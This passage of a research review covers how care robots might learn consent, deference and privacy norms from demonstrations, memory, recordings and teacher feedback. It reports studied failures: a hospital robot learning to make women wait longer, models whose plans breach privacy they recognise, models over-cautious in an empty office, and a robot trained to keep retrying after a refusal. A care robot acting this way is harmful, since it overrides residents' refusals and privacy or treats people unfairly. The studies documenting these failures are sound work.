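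This explanation seems incomplete, because the robot can infer the last signal from its own last action. If the robot has behaved correctly so far and gave care one step ago, the person must have consented. It could therefore follow the rule by acting on any new signal and otherwise repeating its last action.

The algorithm could not learn even that, because it gave each of the six possible states one fixed score. The robot's choice determines whether the next state counts as "care given", but does not affect the next signal. The choice that leads to higher-scoring states on average is therefore best at every step, so the robot will always give care, never give it, or be indifferent. Each of these behaviors is wrong about half the time, which fits the reported range. A reward that scored each action in each situation could have represented the rule.

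Repeating the last action is still a poor substitute for remembering what the person said. If the robot mistakenly touches someone who has refused, it will then act as if touch were permitted until the next signal.

### Adding consent to the state

Kasenberg and colleagues agree that engineers could fix their example by adding a variable to the state that records whether the person currently consents. But they argue that designers don't know in advance which facts about the past a norm will depend on, and that knowing them is almost the same as knowing the norm. Storing the whole history doesn't help, because the robot would never be in the same state twice.

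The objection seems right for consent itself, because anyone who builds a care robot knows that consent matters and can reserve a variable for it. The reply is stronger for conditions that nobody anticipated, such as a resident agreeing to a wash only because her daughter was in the room. Either way, the robot also needs some means of recognising a consent signal. The researchers concede that their own approach relies on having such signals in the state.

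### Inferring the rule itself

Their alternative is to infer an explicit rule from behaviour, using a method from Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. It works as follows:

1. A search program generates candidate formulas, and combines and mutates the better ones.
2. For each formula, it calculates how many steps of a demonstration one would have to skip for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less.
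3. It compares this cost with the cost of random behaviour. A good formula is one that the demonstrator satisfies much better than chance.
4. It keeps the formulas that no other candidate beats on both fit and length.

The method learns what the robot has to remember along with the rule, because each formula comes with a small record of the relevant past. A person can also read and correct the result.

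However, Kasenberg and colleagues did not run this method on the consent task. They argue that it could find the consent rule in principle, since the notation can express it, but that the search would take a long time. They tested the method on a 16-square grid where the demonstrator followed a random reward and no norm. Following the inferred rules often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator received. This suggests that the method is flexible, but it isn't evidence that the method can learn consent.

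The earlier paper gives more reason for doubt. A simulated cleaning robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", but each of 20 searches returned two simpler rules instead, "the room is always clean" and "the room will always be clean at some later point". The program generated the true rule, but shorter rules explained the demonstrations better. Searches averaged about nine hours with the version of the method that considers the demonstrator's actions. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length, and the consent rule has 15 symbols, compared with 5 for the vacuuming rule.

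A preference for short rules is also risky in care. If everyone in the recordings consents and nobody withdraws consent, "always give care" fits the data at least as well as the consent formula and is much shorter. The method would then infer a rule that never lets the robot stop.

### Policies with memory

Some robot policies can now remember much more than the 2018 robot could. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that keeps up to 54 seconds of recent camera images and updates its own written summary of earlier events, such as "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter". It can do tasks that require up to 15 minutes of memory, such as cleaning a kitchen. A summary could easily include "she asked me not to wash her hair".

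Whether it would include that depends on the training. To create training examples, a language model receives a list of subtasks, each marked as a success or failure, and summarises what still matters. The list doesn't include anything the care recipient says. The summary also tends to leave out failed attempts, so that the robot tries again. Trying again is sensible if the robot has dropped a bowl, but if a refusal is labelled as a failed attempt to wash an arm, the robot will learn to keep trying.

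Failures do remain in the short-term memory. Torne and colleagues recorded people stepping in after the robot had failed, or trying to open a fridge door the wrong way before finding the right way. From these recordings, the policy learned to change its approach after a recent mistake. Similarly, recordings of refusals and what a good caregiver did next could perhaps teach a robot how to respond to a refusal.

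A policy with access to its history can also learn to copy its own previous actions, which *Workspace Models* (2026) calls "copycat" behaviour. In the consent task, the person reverses their decision in only about 10% of steps, so a policy that always repeats its last action would match the demonstrator about 90% of the time but fail whenever the person changed their mind.

*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to demonstrations that cover too few of the histories a robot will encounter. In one simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code, so it had to remember how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers trained part of the policy to predict this number. Its predictions improved on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. A policy that received the correct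 information as an input did much better than one that had to work it out from its history. This supports giving a care robot an explicit consent variable, provided that consent can be measured reliably.

One solution is to show the policy only a few key moments from the past. A vision-language model checks the camera images about once a second for events that people have defined for each task, such as a drawer being open. On four tasks with a real robot, this policy had an average success rate of 54%, compared with 13% for a policy that received regular samples of its history. For a bed bath, one key moment might be the person pushing the robot's hand away.

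But each check takes 3 to 5 seconds. A robot wiping at 4 cm per second, like Cody in the forearm experiment, would continue another 12 to 20 cm after the person pushed it away. The robot therefore needs a faster way to stop, such as a touch sensor or software that detects the word "stop". The slower system could then keep the robot from starting again without permission.

### Recordings without refusals

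A policy cannot learn how to respond to refusals if its training recordings contain none, even if it has perfect memory. OpenRoboCare's manikins could not refuse care, and healthy volunteers who have agreed to join a study rarely have a reason to refuse.

In real care, refusals are common, at least among people with dementia. *Nurturing Attentiveness* analyses 26 videos of personal care for people with advanced dementia, divided into 44 sections of about five minutes. Refusals occurred in 32% of the sections. People cared for by relatives most often refused by pushing the caregiver away, and those in care homes by saying no. At a rate of 32%, a collection as long as OpenRoboCare would include about 76 five-minute sections with a refusal.

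*Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia* (Shaw, Ward and colleagues, 2021) found an even higher rate in one American hospital, where 48.9% of 88 care encounters included some rejection of care. Nursing staff used elderspeak, a kind of baby talk, in nearly all the encounters, and it made up more than a quarter of their speech to patients. Earlier research in nursing homes had linked elderspeak to rejection of care. A robot that learned to speak from recordings of these encounters could pick up elderspeak and make people more likely to refuse care.

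Many refusals are also hard to recognise. *Interaction as care in advanced dementia*, a protocol for a video study, notes that people with advanced dementia often communicate through gaze, sounds and body movement, and that carers have to distinguish anxiety from pain even though the signs overlap. *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* says that what is known about how residents express refusal is mostly anecdotal. People who label recordings will therefore sometimes disagree about whether a turned head is a refusal.

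### Clinicians acting as patients

Role-play is a safer way to record people who can refuse. In *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to act as patients during arm exercises led by a humanoid robot. The participants were 14 physiotherapists, 17 occupational therapists, an assistant practitioner and a physiotherapy student, and they averaged 9.9 years of experience.

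Each participant received one of 18 scenarios, which combined six levels of ability with three levels of effort. For example, a patient might move their arm well but work with a robot that asked for too many repetitions. Participants responded as they thought such a patient would, and could end the session whenever they thought the patient would be unable to continue. A researcher controlled the robot remotely. The team recorded 63 sessions, with 5,187 repetitions and 345 spoken answers about how hard the exercises felt.

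When the robot asked for too much, one group of participants still did 87% of the repetitions, while another did only 18%. A manikin could not have shown this range of responses. Clinicians have also seen many patients struggle, so they probably act the part more realistically than student volunteers would.

The team used these recordings to build a simulated patient for training the robot, but left out the freedom to stop. The simulated patient does as many repetitions as it can manage, up to the number the robot requests, and always does at least one. It can report exhaustion, but it cannot end the session. The robot did learn to ask for less by the third set when the simulated patient was having a bad day, but it had no opportunity to learn what to do when someone wants to stop.

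Actors could supply examples of consent and its withdrawal that ordinary recordings lack. One could agree to a wash, withdraw consent halfway through, and then lie silently for two minutes. A robot that remembers the refusal will wait through the silence, while one that considers only the present may start again. Actors would be less useful for reproducing the flinches and muddled answers of someone who is frightened or confused, since a clinician playing the part can only imitate what they have noticed in others.

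### Giving way in hospitals

Robots often have to yield without being asked. Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Robot, Uninterrupted* that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as once every six minutes. A delivery robot that drives through a resuscitation would add a dangerous interruption.

Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*, designed a robot that estimates how urgent each patient's condition is and steers clear of the most urgent cases. It relies on two clues, drawn partly from years of design work with emergency staff: urgent patients have more people around them, and those people move faster. The score is:

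$$\text{urgency} = v \times \frac{P}{1+T}$$

Here *v* is the average amount of movement in a video of the scene, *P* is the largest number of people visible at once, and *T* is the number of patients being treated in the department. With ten patients, a team of six with a movement score of 1 gives an urgency of 0.55, while two people with a movement score of 0.5 give 0.09.

The robot learned its route by trial and error in a simulated grid. It lost 0.30 points for entering a square with an urgent patient and 0.04 for an ordinary move, so it would detour about six squares to avoid one urgent patient. In the hardest comparison, it disturbed an average of 0.3 urgent patients per trip, compared with 1.0 and 1.5 for two standard shortest-path methods. In the other comparisons, all three methods rarely disturbed anyone.

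The test doesn't show whether the robot can recognise urgency, because the researchers labelled the videos as urgent or not by counting the people in them. The 689 clips came from YouTube searches that included medical television series, which probably favour dramatic cases. A patient who collapses alone in a corridor would score zero, because nobody is moving around them yet.

A robot that learns priorities from past records might not need such hand-written clues, but it could also learn which people have usually had to wait. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) gives the example of a hospital robot that learns from historical data that women tolerate longer waits for treatment, and so makes them wait longer, as if they had chosen to.

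Stopping is not always enough to let someone pass. In a simulated hospital in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), stretchers fill the width of a corridor and move at 3 metres per second. The robot would block them if it stopped, and it is too slow to retreat along the corridor. It therefore enters a nearby room and waits for the stretchers to pass before continuing, although entering a patient's room without permission raises a privacy problem. Similarly, if someone says "stop" during a bed bath while the robot is holding her on her side, the robot should lower her safely and cover her before stopping.

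### When a confused person refuses needed care

Suppose a woman with advanced dementia is lying in a wet bed and says no whenever anyone tries to wash her. If she stays there, her skin will become sore and may get infected.

One argument for washing her anyway is that her "no" may not be a decision about washing. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* points out that people with dementia may not understand a question about care or remember how things usually are. Their competence also varies over time and between tasks, so she might be able to choose her clothes but not to weigh the risk of infection. Her family may say that she was always particular about being clean. Accepting her refusal can also do serious harm. Gjellestad, Oksholm and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomy conquers all*, note that home-care nurses' responses to resistance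 strongly affect whether people with dementia get care. A nurse who leaves may be the only visitor that day.

But she can have a good reason to refuse even when she is confused. Her hip may hurt when someone rolls her, or the cloth may be cold. She may object to how the caregiver speaks to her and agree when someone else asks ten minutes later. Washing her by force could terrify her, since she may not understand why a stranger is undressing her, and could make her resist the next wash harder.

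The disagreement is largely about what her refusal means and how much harm a delay would do. Caregivers answer such questions partly from experience with the individual. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 care assistants and 20 family carers for *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, and found that "knowing the person" was central to managing refusals. A motion recording contains very little of that knowledge. The arm movements of a caregiver who gently persuades someone may look much like those of a caregiver who ignores their refusal.

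A robot has more reason than a nurse to stop when a woman refuses care. It is worse at working out what her refusal means, she may be unable to push it away, and nobody has given it a nurse's authority to override her. It should probably make her safe, cover her and call a person. But on a night shift with one caregiver for thirty residents, she could lie in a wet bed for an hour. The care home can limit the wait by setting how quickly someone must answer the robot's calls.

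The robot could also ask her again, as caregivers often do. But the consent formula would let the robot ask every thirty seconds until she gave in, because the twentieth answer counts the same as the first. Someone who knows her has to decide how often the robot may ask and when it should leave her alone.

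## Privacy

A robot can leave a resident alone and still film her from the corner of the room. People use the word "privacy" for several things that a care robot could breach:

- **Bodily privacy** is control over who sees her uncovered.
- **Control over room and company** is a say in who comes in, and in when she has to put up with anybody at all.
- **Control over information** is a say in who learns about her incontinence, her diagnosis or the quarrel with her son.

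A robot can respect one kind of privacy without respecting others. It might keep a patient covered throughout a wash while sending video of her face to a company's server. Another robot might not record anything, yet roll in while she is on the commode. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark for household robots facing conflicts of values, defines privacy as belonging to bystanders as well as users. On a shared ward, bystanders include the woman in the next bed, whom the robot's camera also films.

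In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's influential account, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the context in which it happens. The test is not secrecy, or consent alone, as *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) explains in applying the account to older adults' homes. Whether a flow fits depends on whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. A nurse may tell the doctor in confidence about a resident's pressure sore, but she breaches a norm if she tells the resident's neighbour, even though only the recipient has changed.

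When a caregiver washes someone, only the caregiver sees that person's body, and the memory fades. A robot's camera can let other people see it, such as engineers or a remote operator, and can produce a lasting record. So a robot could copy a considerate caregiver's movements exactly and still break a privacy norm that she followed.

The account works less well when privacy means control over one's room and who is in it. A robot that enters a dark bedroom with its sensors off learns nothing about the sleeper, but it may still frighten her.

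### What residents and relatives want

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people at a nursing home about a planned robot that would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments and walk them there. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Some were interviewed for 30 to 45 minutes, and the researchers also ran two focus groups.

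Residents were generally willing to let the robot into their rooms, but their conditions differed. One wanted it to knock, come in so that the resident could see who was there, and explain why it had come. Another said it should not enter without permission. A recording of a caregiver who knocks and walks straight in would therefore show behavior that the first resident would accept but the second would not.

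Participants liked the idea of the robot making personal small talk on the way to therapy, and residents seemed happy for it to draw on their hobbies and former jobs. But one caregiver thought it should not discuss family or health in the hallway, where others can hear. All the relatives disliked giving the robot information about the family. One bystander would let the robot use what they had told it themselves, but not facts that somebody else had entered, such as where they lived. This closely fits Nissenbaum's account, since the address is the same in both cases and only the sender differs.

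Some residents mainly wanted less company. One did not want to deal with the robot every day, and others preferred to walk back from therapy alone, which worried caregivers because of the risk of falls.

The study is weak evidence about bed baths because it had five residents and a robot that only escorts people. But it shows that people living in the same building can want different things from a robot at the door, so a policy that averages their preferences will be wrong for some of them.

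### Looking away

Privacy norms mostly require people not to look, enter or record, and motion demonstrations rarely show why somebody did nothing. Robots face a further problem because they see differently from people.

A caregiver who turns her head while a resident washes between her own legs stops watching and shows the resident that she has stopped. The turn does both because human eyes pick out detail only in the direction they face. A robot with cameras on several sides can still see the resident wherever its head points. If it copies the turn, it reassures the resident without giving her privacy. This is arguably worse than staring openly, since the resident may trust the gesture and uncover herself.

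To keep the norm, the robot would have to stop capturing images and make that obvious, perhaps by closing a shutter over each lens. No demonstration will teach it this, because caregivers don't have shutters. Closing them is also a safety problem when the robot is holding a wet person on her side. It could close them while she washes herself and it has nothing to hold. At other times, it could close them for a few seconds and rely on touch and force sensors.

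### Knocking, draping and turning away

Some privacy norms do leave visible traces.

| Action | What a recording can show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Knocking | a hand meets the door, a pause, the door opens | what the resident answered, and whether anyone was inside |
| Draping | how much of the body the sheet covers at each moment | who could have seen, and whether the sheet was for modesty or warmth |
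| Turning away | the direction of the head or gaze | whether the caregiver was being discreet or looking for a towel |

Draping is probably the easiest of these to learn, because one can measure it. Let *u(t)* be the number of body regions uncovered during minute *t* of a wash. Total exposure is then:

$$E = \sum_{t} u(t)$$

Suppose a caregiver washes six regions for two minutes each. If she pulls the sheet off at the start, all six regions stay uncovered for 12 minutes, and the exposure *E* is 72 region-minutes. If she uncovers only the region she is washing, *E* is 12 region-minutes. This sixfold difference is visible on video without anyone explaining modesty, and inverse reinforcement learning could turn it into a penalty on uncovered skin. A better measure would weight regions differently, since few people mind showing a forearm.

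Draping a sheet over a wet person protects their modesty and keeps them warm. In a cool room, both purposes call for the same draping, so recordings made there cannot show which one motivated the caregiver. A robot that had learned to drape for warmth would leave the sheet off during a heatwave. Recordings from hot days would help distinguish the two, and so would recordings of interruptions. A caregiver who pulls the sheet up just as somebody opens the door is clearly protecting the person's modesty.

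A robot can easily copy a knock, but learning how long to wait afterward is harder because the wait depends on the answer, which a silent recording omits. To get the pause right, the robot needs the consent signals discussed under deference.

Some recordings capture a caregiver turning away. A head-worn camera turns with her, and gaze-tracking glasses like those in OpenRoboCare record where she looks. But a therapist washing a manikin has little reason to look away.

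### Learning when a norm applies

A privacy norm can forbid an action at one moment and not apply to it ten minutes later. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that uses demonstrations to learn when a norm applies. In its motivating example, a privacy norm applies when a domestic robot enters a bathroom where someone may be present, but not when it enters the kitchen.

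The method works as follows:

1. It splits what the robot observes into a task state *s*, such as the robot's location, and a context *c*, such as whether someone is in the bathroom. The context affects which norms apply, but the robot's actions do not affect the context.
2. It gives the task one reward function, *R₀*, and each norm *k* its own, *R_k*. Each is a weighted sum of features of the task state.
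3. A small neural network, the activation function *g*, takes the state and context and gives every reward a share of the total. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
4. The robot then acts on the combined reward, or in some versions only on the reward with the largest share:

$$R(s\mid c)=\sum_{k=0}^{K} g_k(s,c)\,R_k(s)$$

5. Training adjusts the reward weights and the network together until the demonstrated actions become as probable as possible. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses action *a* with a probability that rises with *Q*, the total reward to expect after taking it:

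$$p(a\mid s,c)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a\mid c)\big)$$

A larger β means that the demonstrator picks the best action more consistently.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a towel from the bathroom. Being in the bathroom earns 10 points under the task reward and loses 20 under the privacy reward. If the room is empty, the network might give the task reward a weight of 0.95 and the privacy reward 0.05, for a combined reward of 8.5. If someone is inside, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, for a combined reward of −17. The robot therefore goes in only when the room is empty, although neither underlying reward has changed.

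Keeping the context separate also greatly reduces computation. If each of five people either wants company or doesn't, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible contexts. According to the researchers' analysis, the computation needed for planning grows with the square of the number of situations, so including the contexts in the state multiplies it by 32², or 1,024. Planning separately for one task reward and five norm rewards multiplies it by only six.

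#### What the experiments tested

Neither experiment involved a bathroom or any kind of care. In one, a simulated waiter had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to the kitchen, serving guests who wanted something and keeping clear of the others. The researchers generated 500 expert trips to train it. The waiter first learned to approach guests and only later to avoid those who wanted nothing, and its behaviour ended up close to the expert's.

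In the other experiment, a supply car followed a marathon runner who was faster than the car. The car was supposed to drive to a supply point if the runner was taking a break there, and to stay away otherwise. It learned to help as often as the expert did. Its rate of unwanted visits rose at first, then fell to a fairly low level over a few hundred rounds of training, whereas the expert never made any.

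With only one supply point, two of the three standard algorithms used for comparison failed to learn when to keep away. The running time of all three grew exponentially as the researchers added guests or supply points, while the new method's grew in proportion to their number.

The avoidance results are the most relevant to privacy. The waiter learned to stay away from a spot that it should approach at other times, using only examples of good behaviour. It could learn this because the examples included both cases and the network received each guest's status as an input. In a nursing home, the equivalent input would be whether the person in the bathroom wants to be alone, which a robot would have trouble finding out.

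A bed bath also violates the assumption that the robot cannot affect the context, because the robot uncovers the person. If "undressed" counts as context, the robot cannot foresee that pulling off the sheet will activate the privacy norm. It might pull off the sheet to reach an arm, find the norm active and back away, leaving the person exposed. Engineers who notice this problem could avoid it by including uncovered skin in the task state.

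### A robot with a written rule

In *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021) gave a robot a written privacy norm instead of having it learn one from demonstrations. The norm was that the robot must never take a picture while in a washroom.

A wheeled robot used laser scans to recognise four kinds of place: a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. In each, a person told it to report who was there, which required it to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and then report. A planner searched for a sequence of actions that achieved this goal without breaking the rule against taking pictures in a washroom. It found one in the first three places. In the washroom it found none, and instead returned the conflict between taking a picture and being there.

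The planner looks ahead, which is useful because making a noise is harmless in itself. A system that checked only the next action would start on the command and detect the problem halfway through. In care, a robot with such a system could stop a task with somebody half undressed instead of declining it at the door.

The test was modest because the researchers played back laser scans they had collected earlier, and the robot did not carry out its plans. They left the task of turning the conflict into a spoken refusal for later work. The rule is also cruder than the norm behind it, because it depends only on the name of the room. It would allow the robot to photograph someone undressing in the study room, or to photograph the washroom from the corridor through an open door.

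One written line banned the robot from taking photographs, a rule it could not have learned from recordings of ordinary washes. An absolute ban like this is also easy to state. But when to enter a bedroom depends on cues that people struggle to list, so a method like that of Guo and colleagues seems a better fit there, provided the robot can detect the cues.

### How well models judge privacy

Vision-language models might supply those cues by judging from a scene whether somebody wants privacy. Recent benchmarks give mixed results.

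Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, described more than 400 scenes to 16 models as structured text. When a scene changed, for example from an empty room to a private meeting, the best model chose the most fitting of three actions in 59% of cases. In another test, someone hid an item such as a surprise gift, and the model was then told to move everything from that spot. The models' plans disturbed the hidden item in 71% to 98% of trials. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, always picked a harmless action when given three to choose from, but its own plans disturbed the item in 78% of trials, so a model can evidently recognise a breach on a list and still include it in a plan.

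*How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (Wang, Shen et al., 2026) tested models with images, video and sound instead of text. The best of 12 models chose the most fitting action 65% of the time. In one scene, a robot had to bring water to a resident, and nine of ten models chose to start talking to the resident even when the resident was on a call. Several stronger models were too cautious in an empty office, where they knocked or postponed the cleaning.

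Another test covered limits mentioned in an earlier conversation. For instance, a person says they don't want the children to see their pill bottles, and later someone unaware of this asks the robot to carry everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The best model selected exactly the right actions in 51% of such cases, compared with 14% for random choice.

Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies. In *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models control a robot through simulated weeks in a household. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0%. Deciding what to tell whom was still one of the three weakest skills, for which pass rates across six developers' best models were between 63% and 68%. In one episode, a man asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, and the robot fails if it reveals the secret, hints at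 it or lies.

Kim and colleagues also reversed some stated household rules, such as serving elders before children. Models that passed under the original rule also passed under the reversed one in 56 of 57 cases, so they were following the rule they were given rather than a general habit. This is encouraging for the resident who wants the robot to wait outside until she answers, because someone can give it that rule. However, none of these benchmarks focuses on intimate care, and a model that can keep a slideshow secret may still fail to look away when it should.

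### The cost of recording intimate care

A robot would learn most about privacy from recordings of real bed baths. They would show when caregivers look away, how they rearrange the sheet when a resident shivers, and what they do when her daughter walks in. But making them would mean filming naked people, many of whom could not understand what the footage was for. A resident who lets a nurse see her naked has not agreed to let a robotics company see her too.

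*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that older adults ask what the robot records, who will see it and how they can stop it. Agreement usually has to be revisited because people's cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit. Some people feel safer with monitoring and accept the intrusion, while others reject sensors that could help them.

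Care workers also disagree about privacy. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study that presented the case of a camera used to detect falls in an older person's bathroom. Caregivers saw monitoring as part of their duty, even if it meant some loss of dignity for the person. Medical staff worried more about dignity and would have respected a request to stop filming. The developers ended up with software that analyses joint movements and does not store the camera images.

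That is a sensible compromise for detecting falls, but it would ruin a recording meant to teach draping. A skeleton of joint positions looks the same whether the person is dressed, under a sheet or naked. Other safeguards also remove evidence along with the intrusion:

| Safeguard | What it hides | What a robot can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring faces | much of the person's identity | how they wince, frown or look away |
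| Masking whole bodies, as some ACME sites did | identity and nakedness | how the caregiver covers them and how they react |
| Keeping only joint positions | skin, face and clothing | whether anything covered them |
| Thermal video | facial and household detail | many small actions |

Hu and Chen (2026), in *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI*, compared thermal and ordinary video of the same events using seven models small enough to run locally. The models correctly identified an average of 59% more interactions between people and objects in the ordinary video. In a separate test on thermal clips, one of the better models recognised 52.3% of actions overall but only 16.7% of coughs, sneezes and yawns. Models also mistook staggering for walking. Thermal video hides faces fairly well, but it is a doubtful safeguard for bodily privacy. Bare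 skin is usually warmer than a sheet, so the video may show quite clearly which parts of someone are uncovered.

Lowering the camera's resolution creates a similar conflict. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026), a study of 149 people, found that the resolution people preferred depended on how close the robot was. In an automated check, images of a given resolution tended to hide less as the robot came nearer. Maintaining privacy would therefore tend to require a lower resolution at close range, where a washing robot most needs to see details such as a bruise.

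Safeguards may also fail to reassure people. The robots in *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) took few photographs, processed much of their data locally and had privacy switches, and the families helped decide where the robots could go. Some participants still found the system intrusive.

A system could extract a few measurements in the room, store only those, and delete the images at once. The measurements could be the exposure *E* for each minute, the time between knock and entry, and the direction of the caregiver's head. These would preserve much of the information the draping norm depends on, but any cue that nobody had thought to measure would be lost with the video. Actors in swimwear could supply fuller recordings, though people who are comfortable being filmed in swimwear are unlikely to react as an embarrassed patient would.

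### Operators who can see into the room

Teleoperation lets a person see through the robot's cameras while it works. The best-known example is NEO, a humanoid robot for the home made by 1X. Fortune (2025) reported that a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset would have to take over its body and cameras for complicated chores such as cleaning the bathroom. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that NEO was on sale for about $20,000 and still relied on an operator in a headset.

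Owners of 1X's NEO robot can bar it from parts of the home, and it may be able to blur people in the operator's view, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better". In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X said that it does not sell the data and that customers can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Opting out presumably does not stop an operator from seeing the room, because the operator has to see it to do the chore. Blurring people would not interfere with vacuuming, but an operator could not give someone a bed bath without seeing them clearly.

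These press accounts cover household chores and don't show what operators see or how care recipients feel about being seen. Privacy will matter more if remote operation spreads to care. An article in The Robot Report proposes stationing humanoids in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities, controlled by workers miles away. It argues that 1X would have to be open about when a person is in control and should protect the operators' anonymity.

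Anonymity may be reasonable for an operator who vacuums a hotel room, but it poorly suits the resident who wanted the robot to come in so they could see who was there. A nurse tells someone her name before undressing them. An operator who will see the same things through a camera should also give their name before the robot touches the sheet.

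## What words, corrections and pretrained models add

A caregiver who shows a trainee how to give a bed bath also talks. She says "curtain first", shakes her head when the trainee lifts the sheet too far, and explains that the woman in the next bed can see. Her movements alone fit many different norms (the argument from ambiguity), but her words and corrections rule some of them out. A robot could get similar help from a teacher, a model trained on text and images, or stated reasons for a norm.

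### How people teach norms to a robot

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) propose a "norm-learning game" in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*. A simulated robot starts with a short list of norms, receives a task, such as taking medication to a patient's room, and proposes a plan. A teacher from the community where the robot will work then corrects the plan. If the robot has misjudged the situation, the teacher names the right one. If it lacks a norm, such as announcing itself when it brings medication, the teacher adds it. If it walks straight through an open door when it should announce itself first, the teacher tells it which action matters more.

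The robot can make mistakes in the game without hurting anyone. This helps most with prohibitions, because a robot would see few breaches to learn from on a well-run ward. People also find prohibitions harder to think of. The researchers showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes and gave them up to a minute to type what one is supposed to do there, or what is not allowed. People listed an average of 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene, and agreed less about the prohibitions. A teacher may therefore forget to mention the norms that a recording doesn't show.

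Prohibitions carry over between places better than prescriptions do. Among the ten norms of each type that people named most often for each scene, 87.5% of prescriptions belonged to only one scene, compared with 46% of prohibitions. A prohibition taught for the bathroom therefore has a reasonable chance of applying in the bedroom too.

Most people who teach a robot both instruct it and evaluate what it does. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants trained a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct it or evaluate the actions it proposed, and 89.5% did both. They switched between the two depending on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how well it had been learning. A training method that accepts only one kind of feedback would miss some of the information these teachers give.

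Teaching also affects the teacher. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) assigned people either to teach a virtual robot or to supervise it over 15 trials. The researchers controlled the robot's performance, which improved from error-prone to nearly flawless. Teachers lost less trust than supervisors after the early mistakes, gave themselves more credit for the improvement, and trusted the robot more on additional tasks. That last result is a little worrying for care, because a nurse who has taught a robot to knock may too readily trust it to leave at the right time.

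### Combining instructions and scores

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, built an algorithm that learns from both kinds of teaching. The robot keeps an estimate of the reward function, with adjustable weights *w*, and derives its policy π from that estimate. Each piece of feedback changes the weights so as to reduce a loss. When the teacher names the correct action *a*\* in situation *s*, the loss is:

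$$L_{\text{instruct}} = -\log \pi_w(a^{*}\mid s)$$

When the teacher instead gives a score *f* to the action *a* that the robot took, it is:

$$L_{\text{evaluate}} = -f\,\log \pi_w(a\mid s)$$

A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. An instruction is mathematically the same as a score of +1 for an action the robot may not have taken.

The two signals complement each other because a robot can learn what to do from an instruction and what not to do from a negative score. Suppose a robot at a bedside can start wiping, ask permission, wait or leave, and is equally likely to do any of them. If it starts wiping and the caregiver gives it −2, it has reason to avoid wiping but doesn't know which of the other three actions was right. If she instead tells it to ask permission, it knows what to do but has no reason to rank wiping below waiting.

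Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated teachers on a grid of 50 coloured squares, where the robot had to reach a goal and avoid prohibited colours. A larger share of instruction tended to reduce violations, while a larger share of evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation balanced the two aims best, though the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

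How the teacher chose the scores mattered more. Some simulated teachers scored each action by also considering what the robot was likely to do afterwards. With these teachers, robots that planned far ahead reached the goal but broke many norms, while those that planned only a short way ahead broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Robots did much better with teachers who judged only the latest action, assuming perfect behaviour from then on, because the learning algorithm treats each score as a judgement of the latest action.

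A real caregiver might easily score the robot in the wrong way. If she says "well done" at the end of a wash, the robot may credit whatever it did last, such as opening the curtain. It would be better for her to comment on each step as it happens, though the person in the bed could find it unpleasant to hear constant feedback on the robot's behaviour.

The grid is also far simpler than a bedroom. The robot already knew that colour was the relevant feature and had only five colours to learn about. A related paper, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), made learning faster by letting teachers say which rooms the robot could enter instead of correcting its path through each one. Care staff would probably rather say "not while she's on the commode" than correct individual movements, but the robot can follow that instruction only if it can tell when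 she is on the commode.

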